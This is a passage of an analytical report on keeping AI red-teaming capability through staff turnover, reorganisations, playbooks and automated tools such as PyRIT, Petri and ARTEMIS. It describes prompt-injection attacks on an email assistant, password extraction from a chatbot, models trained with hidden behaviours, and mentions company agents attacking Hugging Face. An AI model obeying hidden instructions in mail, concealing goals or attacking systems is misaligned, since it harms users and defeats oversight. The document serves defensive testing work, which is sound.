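The sponsor also has to hear bad news. In Zenko's *Red Team Wisdom From Experts*, General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior officer in the US armed forces, recalls that when he received his fourth star in 2008, another four-star general told him nobody would ever tell him the truth again. If this is even partly true, the people with enough authority to protect a red team are the least likely to learn about a problem through ordinary channels. They need testers who can report to them directly and are willing to do so.

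Training may make people more willing to speak up. Ellyn Ogden, who coordinated polio eradication for the US Agency for International Development, went through an intensive exercise run by the US Army's red-team school. She told Zenko that it made her "more confident and bold to raise matters with seniors". He considers this effect typical but says it may be temporary. Speaking up is risky for testers without a sponsor's support, though, and sponsors' interest comes and goes. Dan Erwin, a security officer at Dow Chemical, joked that the best way to interest managers in a disaster plan was to burn down the building across the street. Support prompted by a disaster elsewhere can fade as people forget it. The Army school also eventually lost its backing.

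### Why people leave, and what reorganisations break

A company can weaken a red team even if nobody resigns. Ali and colleagues (2023), whose work Ren and colleagues summarise, studied how technology companies handle AI ethics and identified three obstacles: pressure to launch products, demand for numbers when ethical questions can rarely be quantified, and reorganisations that disrupt institutional memory and important relationships.

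Through those relationships, a red-team tester learns over time which engineer owns the email filter, which manager will ignore a written report but act on a live demonstration, and why the company rejected a particular repair last year. After a reorganisation, the tester may be just as skilled, but the filter has a new owner and the manager who remembered last year's decision runs a different product. The team then has to earn trust again from people who haven't seen its earlier findings confirmed.

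Ali and colleagues also found that these conditions make raising a concern personally risky, particularly for workers from marginalised backgrounds. They studied AI ethics workers rather than red teams. Their findings about relationships apply fairly well to red teams, since both kinds of staff need product teams to act on what they report. The finding on personal risk applies less well, because a tester who can demonstrate a flaw is safer than a colleague who can only warn about one. The weather-software case suggests that testers are not completely safe either.

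Exposure to harmful material gives testers another reason to leave. They may spend hours provoking, reading and labelling violent or pornographic output. Most of the employers participants described to Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that staff were responsible for their own mental health. Another feared that he was adding to his colleagues' distress.

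An engineer at one company said that men at first did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. Some found it distressing and moved to other work or left, including the senior colleague who had introduced her to the team. He told her that the images had affected his sex life. Managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. This may have reduced turnover, but it exposed other people to the same material. This is only one company's story, and the interviews don't show what share of red-team departures are due to strain.

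Career prospects and pay probably matter too. Ren and colleagues review research that found responsible AI work often falls to volunteers and rarely helps their careers. Gray Swan's 2025 contest offered job interviews, which suggests that at least some employers were competing for people who could break models. Good evidence on how many testers leave for better pay is hard to find, but the causes of turnover need different responses. A rise might keep a tester whom a competitor wants to hire, but it would not make violent images less distressing or restore contacts lost in a reorganisation.

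### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in 2026 while several prominent people left. In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His work included evaluating dangerous model capabilities. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post covering both research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

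Such a merger could help or hurt a red team. An executive who runs both research and safety can bring testers in early, when problems are easier to fix, and Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development for much the same reason. But that executive also has to deliver new models and is accountable for any delay, and can now settle alone a disagreement that two executives might once have taken to the chief executive.

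The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023, assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and then added a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper had not withdrawn its story. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the disagreement is at least partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

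Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together. That would matter most for risks that span subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to obtain dangerous biological data. But when several people are each responsible for a subject, the company loses less expertise if one of them leaves. Constantin also notes that nobody appears to have lost a job, so most of the skill was presumably still inside the company.

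David Robinson's resignation drew more attention. He published an essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in *The Atlantic* in early October. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the framework it uses to judge dangerous capabilities, and overseen safety reports for 12 major model launches. He complains that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his view that OpenAI and other laboratories work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

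Redundancy here means having enough layers of protection that no single mechanical failure or human error leads to disaster. Robinson was not saying that OpenAI had too few spare testers, but the idea also applies to staff. If leaders would stop listening to a red team when one executive left, that executive is a single point of failure, and a second sponsor would add redundancy.

How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If they miss the same attacks, the combined figure stays at 10%. Two filters trained on the same examples may well miss the same attacks. Two sponsors who report to the same executive and work to the same launch date could likewise fail together.

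Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. Before companies build significantly more capable models, he also wants new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

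None of these departures shows by itself that OpenAI became worse at testing. Robinson led the writing of safety reports, which is different from directing the tests, although one Mint article describes him as leader of the whole Safety Systems team. The same article names ten prominent people who had left OpenAI during the year, including the chief operating, revenue and marketing officers. Only two of the ten, Heidecke and the head of ethics, had titles that referred to safety or ethics. This suggests that the upheaval went well beyond safety staff, although a journalist's selection can't establish a rate of turnover.

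Some evidence also suggests that the evaluations continued. In September OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability, its first such rating for any model. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports the company's statement that it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. So after the reorganisation OpenAI still had people who could reach a conclusion that would delay a model, and leaders who would accept it. That counts in the company's favour, but rating a model's abilities is a different task from finding unknown weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders also had unusually strong reasons to listen that autumn, because the company's own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

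Departures can also be temporary. Aleksander Madry, who led Preparedness when it began, moved to other research in 2024 and left OpenAI in May 2026. He returned in October to work on safety, after the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked him to. OpenAI presumably thought he would be hard to replace, which is mild evidence that it depends on particular leaders. In November OpenAI announced embedded assessors from four outside organisations, though critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the assessors' access was too narrow.

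To show that the reorganisation damaged OpenAI's red teaming, someone would have to compare the months before and after July. Useful measures would be how much access testers had, how many severe weaknesses they found per hour of work, and how long engineers took to fix them.

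## What written playbooks preserve

A playbook stays behind when a tester resigns or a reorganisation splits a team, so writing one is the obvious first remedy for dependence on individuals. How much capability it preserves depends on what the team puts in it.

### The parts of a playbook

For the email assistant, a full playbook might contain entries like these:

| Part | Example entry | Main use |
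|---|---|---|
| Threat list | A stranger who can email the user wants copies of private messages | Discovery, as a starting point |
| Test procedure | Send the hidden instruction 50 times from a new account and record everything the assistant does | Regression testing |
| Severity rules | Treat any forwarding of private mail as severe, even if it happens once in 50 tries | Both |
| Case log | The exact email that worked in March, the model version, and the repair | Regression testing |
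| Failed attempts, with reasons | An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation failed because the assistant could not open invitations | Discovery |

A threat list points a newcomer towards parts of the product that are worth attacking. Majumdar and colleagues offer similar guidance as questions, grouped into seven stages of a system's life from inception to retirement. At the design stage, for example, a team asks how someone could corrupt or intercept the flow of data. A newcomer who asks this about the email assistant should soon notice that strangers control part of what it reads, but still has to write the sentence that makes it forward the inbox.

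The value of a question also depends on who answers it. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most company employees who do red teaming know little about law, history or culture outside their technical field. If the team's only lawyer leaves, the playbook will still contain its questions about legal risk, but the remaining testers may not be able to answer them.

A threat list cannot include threats that nobody has thought of. CSET suggests partly solving this by narrowly limiting what a model may do instead of listing everything it must not do. The email assistant might be allowed only to read mail, write drafts, and send messages that the user has approved. If it then deletes a contact, a newcomer can recognise the failure even though nobody had listed it, but somebody still has to find the input that causes it.

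Regression testing relies mostly on the test procedure and the case log. A log entry needs the full text of the attack, the model version, its settings, the number of tries and the repair that followed. Without these, a tester may get a different result and not know why. CSET also proposes measuring the edit distance between prompts that get past different versions of a model, which is the number of characters or words a tester has to change to turn one prompt into the other. If last year's attack works again after a change of three words, the repair blocked little more than the original wording.

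A team can build its playbook from existing material. Majumdar and colleagues recommend organising much of the testing around MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against computer systems.

A record of failed attempts saves newcomers from repeating dead ends, and if it includes the reasons for failure, they can tell when to try again. These attempts are easy to leave out because they lead to no report and no repair. The failed attack in the table, for example, is worth retrying once engineers let the assistant open calendar invitations. Recording only that "calendar invitations don't work" would have discouraged the newcomer from trying.

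The number of tries also matters. If an attack works 6% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has a 54% chance of seeing no success (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54) and may record it as a failure. It takes 49 tries to bring that chance below 5%. If the log gives the number of tries, a newcomer can tell an attack that almost certainly doesn't work from one that the team gave up on early.

### Whether structured instructions widen the search

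Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind tried a more systematic kind of threat list in January 2024. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how 225 people attacked a proprietary language model in 8,360 conversations. Software assembled each tester's instructions from up to five parts: a rule the model should break, how hard to push, a use to imitate (such as searching for information), a topic the tester chose, and sometimes a demographic group to target.

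A company could build the same kind of generator for the email assistant. Ten threats, three levels of effort and five uses would produce 150 assignments from 18 short entries. A newcomer could start on any of them without asking a colleague what to do. The workload grows quickly, though, if the company wants reliable results for every assignment. At 20 conversations each, it would need 3,000.

*STAR* claims that structured instructions improved coverage of the possible harms. To check, the researchers sorted samples of conversations into 20 topics by similarity of meaning, comparing their own exercise with Anthropic's 2022 crowdwork and the DEF CON event, both of which gave testers more open instructions. The largest topics in *STAR* were bias involving women, racism, and medicine, as the researchers intended. Anthropic's crowdworkers concentrated on crime and sexually explicit stories,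 and the DEF CON volunteers on passwords, personal data and questions about how the models were trained.

Applying the concentration score to the published counts of topics, instead of to testers, gives a rough check. The conversations are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 7.4 topics in *STAR*, 8.3 in Anthropic's exercise and 10.3 at DEF CON. By this measure, the structured instructions produced slightly less variety. The figures depend on how the researchers divided the topics, and testers in an exercise aimed at social harms had no reason to cover passwords. Even so, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the summary makes, which is that structured instructions direct testers well to chosen areas without making their attacks much more repetitive.

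Weidinger and colleagues also compared existing data from exercises with different models and aims rather than running an experiment, as they acknowledge. A fairer test would give randomly chosen testers either structured or open instructions and have everyone attack the same model.

Real users complained about other things. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users had flagged as undesirable, but only 1% of those in *STAR*. Conversations about images and software made up another 13% of the flagged set, and *STAR* had none, probably partly because its testers could not upload files. The gap shows how strongly a list's author determines what testers look at. The lists of banned keywords that some Chinese testers used had the same problem. The gap doesn't prove that the *STAR* testers missed serious weaknesses, because users flag many things that are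 not security flaws.

Structured instructions helped with one discovery. Because the software combined race and gender at random, the researchers could compare the model's behaviour towards many combinations. They could not predict that behaviour by adding the separate effects of race and gender. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes and hate about some groups of non-White women than about others. The method didn't rely on an inventive tester suspecting this, though someone had to choose race and gender as the things to combine. The finding about particular groups came from exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

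The researchers also planned for half the attacks on each demographic group to come from testers who belonged to it, because members might know the relevant stereotypes better. They found no significant difference in success between members and outsiders. This is mild evidence that clear instructions can substitute for some personal knowledge, but the comparison did not test technical skill in breaking models.

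Weidinger and colleagues think fixed assignments could make it harder for highly skilled testers to use their expertise, and suggest that these testers treat the assignments as inspiration. A programme could reasonably require newcomers to follow the assignments and let veterans deviate from them. That would preserve a minimum level of testing after the veterans leave, but not what they achieved by deviating from the assignments.

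### Rules and past decisions

Raters from the targeted group decided that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for raters from outside it, even though everyone applied the same written policy. A programme that replaces its raters could therefore report a different number of failures even if the model, the attacks and the rules stayed the same.

Overall agreement among raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. Some of the disagreement came from questions the policy didn't settle, such as whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule and whether a model was at fault if the attacker had tricked it.

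*STAR* had a procedure for disagreements between raters. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the third raters usually weighed both arguments instead of just taking a side.

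These explanations belong in a playbook's case log. A new rater who reads how colleagues handled ten fictional stories will probably apply the rule more consistently than one who has read only the rule. The log can also record why the team rejected a complaint, which may keep newcomers from reopening an argument the team settled a year earlier.

### What the writer doesn't know to write down

Some knowledge is missing from documents because the people who have it don't know that it matters. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reports that none of them built a working laser from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had contact with somebody who had already built one, though such contact did not guarantee success.

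One difficulty, which Collins explained in later work, was that the wires between some of the components had to be short. Some people with working lasers had short wires only because of how they had arranged the other parts, and they did not realise that the length mattered. They could have written completely honest instructions and still left out the wire length.

A red-team tester could make the same mistake. Suppose Ana always exchanges a few friendly messages with a chatbot before she asks for anything forbidden. She thinks she succeeds because of her final prompt, so she records only that. Her successor pastes the prompt into a new conversation, gets a refusal, and concludes that the engineers have fixed the flaw.

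The comparison with lasers has limits, because AI red teaming is much easier to record. A computer can automatically save every word of Ana's conversation, including the friendly messages she considers irrelevant. No 1970s laboratory could record every physical detail of a laser so easily. A company can therefore preserve much of what testers do unconsciously, as long as it saves whole conversations and not just the prompts testers choose to report.

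The saved conversations still won't show what Ana decided against trying. If she considers five replies to a refusal and sends one, the log contains only that one. A newcomer can learn many of her habits by studying a hundred of her conversations, but will have to work out the reasons behind her choices and may get them wrong.

### How quickly organisations forget

Economists who study factories have tried to measure how fast an organisation loses what it has learned. A common model is:

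K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of knowledge at the end of month t, and K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives each month, so it lies between 0 and 1. q(t) is the new experience gained during the month, which might be the number of ships a shipyard builds or the number of tests a red team runs.

If the organisation learns nothing new, the share of its original knowledge that remains after six months is λ⁶. A λ of 0.75 leaves 18%, whereas a λ of 0.95 leaves 74%. The difference also matters for a team that keeps working. If q is the same every month, the stock eventually settles at the level where new learning exactly replaces what the team forgets:

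K = λK + q, so K = q ÷ (1 − λ)

A team that gains ten units of knowledge a month would level off at 40 units if λ is 0.75 and at 200 if λ is 0.95, which is five times as much knowledge for the same amount of work.

The best-known estimates come from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that knowledge in the yards decayed by about 15% to 25% a month (a λ of 0.75 to 0.85), according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes the researcher César Hidalgo. At those rates, a yard that stopped building ships would have 3% to 14% of its knowledge left after a year.

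Later work casts doubt on such rapid forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard switches to a more difficult ship, each vessel takes more hours, and a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may mistake the extra hours for forgetting. Thompson found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

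The blog post puts Thompson's estimates of knowledge loss at 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 48% to 69% after a year. A λ of 0.95 falls within the monthly range, but the figures are second-hand and Thompson's own summary casts more doubt on forgetting. The Minneapolis Fed's *is forgetting a problem* describes another study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and a co-author, which also suggests that forgetting matters less than economists had thought.

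Thompson's objection applies to red teams, because findings can fall when the team gets weaker or when the product gets safer. Anyone who estimates λ from the number of findings has to separate these two causes first, just as Thompson had to separate forgetting from changes in the ships.

The shipyard figures don't transfer well to red teams. A yard had thousands of workers, so its knowledge could fade gradually as people came and went, but a red team of six loses knowledge in jumps. Suppose such a team normally keeps 98% of its knowledge each month, but only Ana knows 40% of the total. If she leaves and the team learns nothing new, it will have 53% of its original knowledge after six months (0.98⁶ × 0.6). If she had written down half of what only she knew, it would have 71%. In both cases, most of the loss comes from her departure, which an average monthly rate wouldn't show.

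### Procedures and staff turnover

Evidence from retail suggests that procedures can protect performance when staff leave. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, studied 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced at stores whose managers tolerated deviations from standard procedures, but turnover did no harm where managers enforced the procedures closely.

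The stores belonged to the same chain and presumably had much the same manuals, so the difference was mainly whether managers enforced them. Managers who enforce procedures may also be better at hiring and training, which could account for part of the result. Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that repeats known tasks. Their advice fits regression testing well, but it gives little reason to think that procedures would preserve the ability to find new problems.

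Public-sector evidence suggests that written procedures can offset only so much turnover, even in routine work. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (Wynen et al., 2019) compared 30 divisions of a single agency. For tasks with detailed rules and standards, performance improved as turnover rose from a low level, then worsened as turnover rose further. A few departures may help by making room for people with new ideas or more energy, but when many people leave at once, too few may remain to show newcomers how the procedures work in practice. A six-person red team that loses four testers in a year is therefore in a much worse position than one that loses a single tester, even if both have the same playbook.

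A laboratory experiment by Rao and Argote, *Organizational Learning and Forgetting* (2006), gives better evidence of cause because the researchers chose which groups lost members. Replacing people did less damage in groups with a clear structure than in groups left to organise themselves. This supports the idea that roles and routines store some of what a group knows. The groups were small, as red teams are, but they performed a simple production task over a short period, which is less like a red team's work.

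For a red team, structure could mean that one person always checks the log before a release, another confirms each reported flaw, and a third decides its severity. A newcomer who takes over one of these jobs knows what colleagues expect and whom to ask, and does not need to be a brilliant tester.

### Having a document and using it

Surgery offers a warning against treating a document's existence as proof that people work differently. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed eight hospitals in eight cities as they introduced a 19-item checklist. Staff had to confirm basic details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications from 11% to 7%.

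*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reported a much larger test, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. It compared results for three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

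One explanation is that the eight hospitals changed how their surgical teams worked, with training and close attention from the researchers, while many Ontario hospitals mainly completed a form. The province had told hospitals to report their use of checklists publicly, which gave them a reason to show high compliance whether or not anyone's behaviour had changed. But Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, so there was less room for improvement. The study of eight hospitals had no comparison group, so some of the improvement it found may have had other causes. The Ontario results don't rule out a modest benefit.

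An AI company could make the same mistake by reporting that its red team used the playbook before every release. A tester can tick "tried variants of known attacks" after changing a single word or after two days of work, and the record would look the same. To check whether the playbook affects practice, a manager could read the saved conversations from a few completed tests each month and ask a second tester to repeat the tests.

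Even a playbook that everyone follows won't preserve a sponsor's support. The US Army's red-team school had a handbook, and the school closed anyway.

### Why old attacks lose value

Red teaming is harder to preserve in a playbook than shopkeeping or surgery, because a successful red team makes its own notes out of date. A procedure for restocking shelves will still work next month, but when a red team reports an attack, engineers try to make that attack fail. The more reliably they fix what the team writes down, the fewer working attacks the playbook contains.

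The forgetting model can show this if we split λ into two parts:

λ = r × u

Here r is the share of its knowledge that the team still has after a month, and u is the share of that knowledge that still works against the product. A playbook raises r but has little effect on u. Suppose a better playbook raises r from 0.95 to 0.99. If the product never changed (u = 1), the team would have 94% of its useful knowledge after six months instead of 74%. If repairs made a tenth of it useless every month (u = 0.9), the team would have 50% instead of 39%. Even with the better playbook, the team would lose half its useful knowledge in six months, mostly because of repairs.

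These figures are only illustrative, and different kinds of knowledge age at different rates. The exact sentence that tricks the email assistant may stop working after one update, while the general weakness, that the assistant sometimes treats text in incoming mail as an instruction, could last for years. A team that wants its playbook to help with discovery should therefore record the general weakness alongside each example and explain why the attack worked, as far as anyone understands it.

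Attacks remain useful for regression testing after engineers fix the weaknesses they exploit, but the tests can mislead if the engineers train the model on every attack in the log. The model may learn to refuse those exact messages and still obey reworded ones, so it would get a perfect score on the next test while being only slightly safer. A red team could write 40 variants of an attack, give the engineers 30, and keep the other ten to check the repair. It would need to write new variants once the engineers had seen those ten.

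Secrecy can also keep a playbook from the people who need it. CSET notes that revealing how a company tests its software for weaknesses carries security risks, and a detailed playbook could be very useful to a real attacker, so a company has good reason to restrict who can read it. But if only two veterans have access and both leave, their replacements may get little help from it. Companies can reduce this risk by tying access to a job, so that whoever takes over the job gets access automatically.

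The playbook also needs regular additions. CSET points out that an exercise captures a model at one moment, and that tracking changes requires repeating the tests or making red teaming part of the company's normal testing. In the forgetting model, a team that runs tests but never writes up what it learned adds to its members' knowledge, while the playbook's q stays at zero. The playbook could look complete for a year after it has stopped being very useful.

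A laboratory could measure what its playbook preserves by keeping an old version of its product, the playbook as it stood when that version was released, and a list of the flaws that testers found in that version later. It would give the playbook to half of a group of new testers and only basic instructions to the other half, then have both halves attack the old version for the same number of hours. If the testers with the playbook did better only on flaws the playbook already described, it would have preserved regression testing. If they also found more of the later flaws, it would have preserved some of the team's ability to discover new ones.

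## Building expertise into automated testing tools

A playbook needs somebody to carry out its tests. Software can run thousands of them overnight, so a company might hope to keep an expert's skill by building it into a tool. The tool usually contains ideas for attacks and rules for judging the results.

### How a tester's knowledge gets into a tool

Suppose Ana knows that the email assistant sometimes obeys instructions in incoming mail. She writes down what an attacker would want, adds a few messages that have worked, and describes what a successful attack looks like. Testers call these starting points seeds. One language model rewrites her messages in hundreds of ways and sends them to the assistant. Another model, called the scorer or judge, marks the replies that look like failures. Ana reads the marked replies, discards false alarms and adjusts her seeds for the next run.

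Microsoft's free toolkit PyRIT follows this pattern. It began as a set of one-off scripts, which the company's red team improved while testing real products (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). The toolkit contains stored prompts, converters that rephrase or translate them, scorers, and a component that combines these into a complete attack. It also automatically saves every exchange, including each prompt before and after conversion, so a successor has the full conversations needed to write a playbook.

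In one demonstration, PyRIT used a language model to extract passwords from a chatbot built as a practice game. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report success on the first four of its ten levels. People had built the scorers for the game and written a detailed objective for the attacking model, which suggested a story to tell and a way to disguise the answer. The model worded the messages and kept trying, but much of the idea for the attack came from the objective.

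Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool of the same name that looks for broader misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates any software the scenario needs, and adapts to the tested model's replies. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 scales, and the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

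Some of the testers' knowledge went into the auditor's standing instructions. Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or kept pressing the same request. Anthropic's researchers noticed these problems in the transcripts and rewrote the instructions, for instance by telling the auditor to rewind sooner. Building a tool can make a team put some of its tacit knowledge into words, because the software's mistakes show what the team forgot to explain.

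Petri also saves a lot of engineering time. One experiment took Anthropic more than an afternoon to build, and recreating it with Petri a few months later took about 15 minutes. By then the researchers knew exactly which experiment they wanted, so the comparison doesn't show how much time Petri saves someone who is still looking for an idea.

### What Microsoft automated and what it left to people

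*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of such tools in daily use. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had run more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, and the volume had made fully manual testing impractical. The team used the tool PyRIT to produce variations of prompts, run known attack strategies and score straightforward replies. Repeating a test many times also let the team estimate how often a failure would occur.

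People still chose which risks to test, designed attacks that combined several weaknesses, and defined new kinds of harm. In one operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias by writing prompts about office workers that didn't mention gender, sending each prompt 50 times, and labelling the pictures by hand. Software can easily repeat a prompt, but somebody first had to suspect that pictures of a secretary talking to a boss could reveal gender bias.

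Another operation found a flaw in an outdated video-processing component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. The component was ordinary software around the AI, so a tool that only sent text to the language model would have missed the flaw.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated scorers worked well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they needed specialists to judge the replies. They also worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. Automation can therefore change whom a programme depends on. If a tool produces a thousand medical answers overnight, the team needs fewer people to write prompts, but losing its only doctor becomes more serious.

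Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their experience with a tool their own team built, so their account is better evidence of how the team divided the work than of how well that division worked. They say that PyRIT helped them find important weaknesses faster and cover more risks, but they don't compare similar operations with and without it. They also conclude that only people can assess the full range of interactions users might have with AI, a professional judgement they did not test.

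Microsoft later built PyRIT into a commercial product, the AI Red Teaming Agent. Microsoft (2025) told customers that skilled testers can be a bottleneck, and that the agent would let them use Microsoft's expertise. Customers get attack strategies that Microsoft's testers developed, but not the testers' judgement about which risks matter most in their own products.

### People and tools on the same targets

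In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied a public platform run by the security company Dreadnode, where users tried to make protected AI systems reveal secret strings of text. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

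The users chose their own methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of automation alone. People who can write a program to attack a model may be better testers anyway. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation, partly from the number of requests. They initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, which tends to put the most persistent people in the automated group. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so much of the advantage may come from trying more often.

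Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and software try the variations. This is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who mixed manual and automated work solved 63.1%. The lower rate doesn't show that human involvement hurts, because people may have started by hand and turned to automation only when a challenge proved difficult.

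Every challenge also had a fixed goal, as in the public contests, and the platform could automatically check whether an attempt met it. A tool can keep trying until it meets such a goal, but a red team looking for an unknown harm may have no such goal.

A more controlled comparison found that people and software missed different vulnerabilities. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines. The target was not an AI system, so the study is more useful for comparing how people and agents search than for predicting which would find more flaws in a chatbot.

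The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall with nine valid findings, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten found, because reaching the flaw required a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS used badly. But it found a flaw that every professional missed. They gave up when their browsers could not open an old server's web page, while ARTEMIS connected without a browser.

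Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. With enough help, it found each flaw at least once, but rarely when the hint was little more than the name of the machine. This suggests it could carry out the attacks but often failed to recognise where one was possible. If the same is true of AI red teaming, a company that automates the attacks still depends on whoever can provide the hints.

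ARTEMIS was also worse value for money than the headline figures suggest. The study compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version came seventh, behind five of the ten people, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both versions used models from 2025, and newer models may do better or cost less.

Together, the ten professionals found 49 different valid flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed. A company that replaced one of them with the better version of ARTEMIS might have lost little, but replacing all ten with a single run would have lost a great deal. Comparing ten runs with ten people would be fairer, although runs of the same program might overlap more than the work of people with different habits. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions.

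Comparisons like these also depend on who takes part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests attract many beginners, so an average human score can make automation look better than it would against experts.

### What AI agents can do as auditors

The 2026 studies suggest that human choices affect results even when software carries out the attacks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. The versions differed in which harm they named, how precisely they named it, and features such as length. The researchers gave every version to the same attacking model, which produced 22,500 attacks in total on five target models.

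Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Only some of the five original sets of instructions had examples, so other differences among the sets may explain part of the gap. The evidence on type of harm is stronger because the researchers varied it deliberately. They estimate that changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

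Feffer and colleagues conclude that a report of few failures is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. That seems right, but their claim that instructions "strongly shape" the results needs some qualification, because all the factors in their statistical analysis, including the target model, explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. A team that has lost its expert risks continuing to use her instructions with their gaps unfixed.

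*AuditBench* (2026) tested AI agents as investigators. It trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and gave an agent various tools for discovering them. The agent did not always make good use of the accurate clues a tool produced. A human specialist might use the same clues better, but a company still needs to check both the quality of a tool's output and whether the person or agent receiving it can act on it.

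In October 2025 Anthropic judged from its experience with Petri that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations of one that a person had written. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that its researchers still spent most of their time brainstorming when developing seeds, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. These are the developers' impressions, and models have improved quickly since then, so this limit may not last.

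This work supports keeping people who can decide where to look, but it doesn't show how many a company needs or how expert they have to be. None of the studies removed the specialists from an established red team and measured what the remaining staff found with the same tools.

### The work that remains

Someone has to choose the threats before a tool can test for them. If an email assistant gains the ability to open calendar invitations and nobody updates the tool, the tool may keep testing it with only ordinary messages and report that it is safe.

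The scoring model needs checking too. When Anthropic had five models judge the same Petri transcripts, one tended to give the lowest or highest possible score and consistently underrated worrying behaviour. Another, OpenAI's GPT-5, appeared more lenient towards OpenAI's models than the other judges were. Anthropic advises users to read a representative sample of transcripts themselves, which requires somebody who can tell when the judge is wrong.

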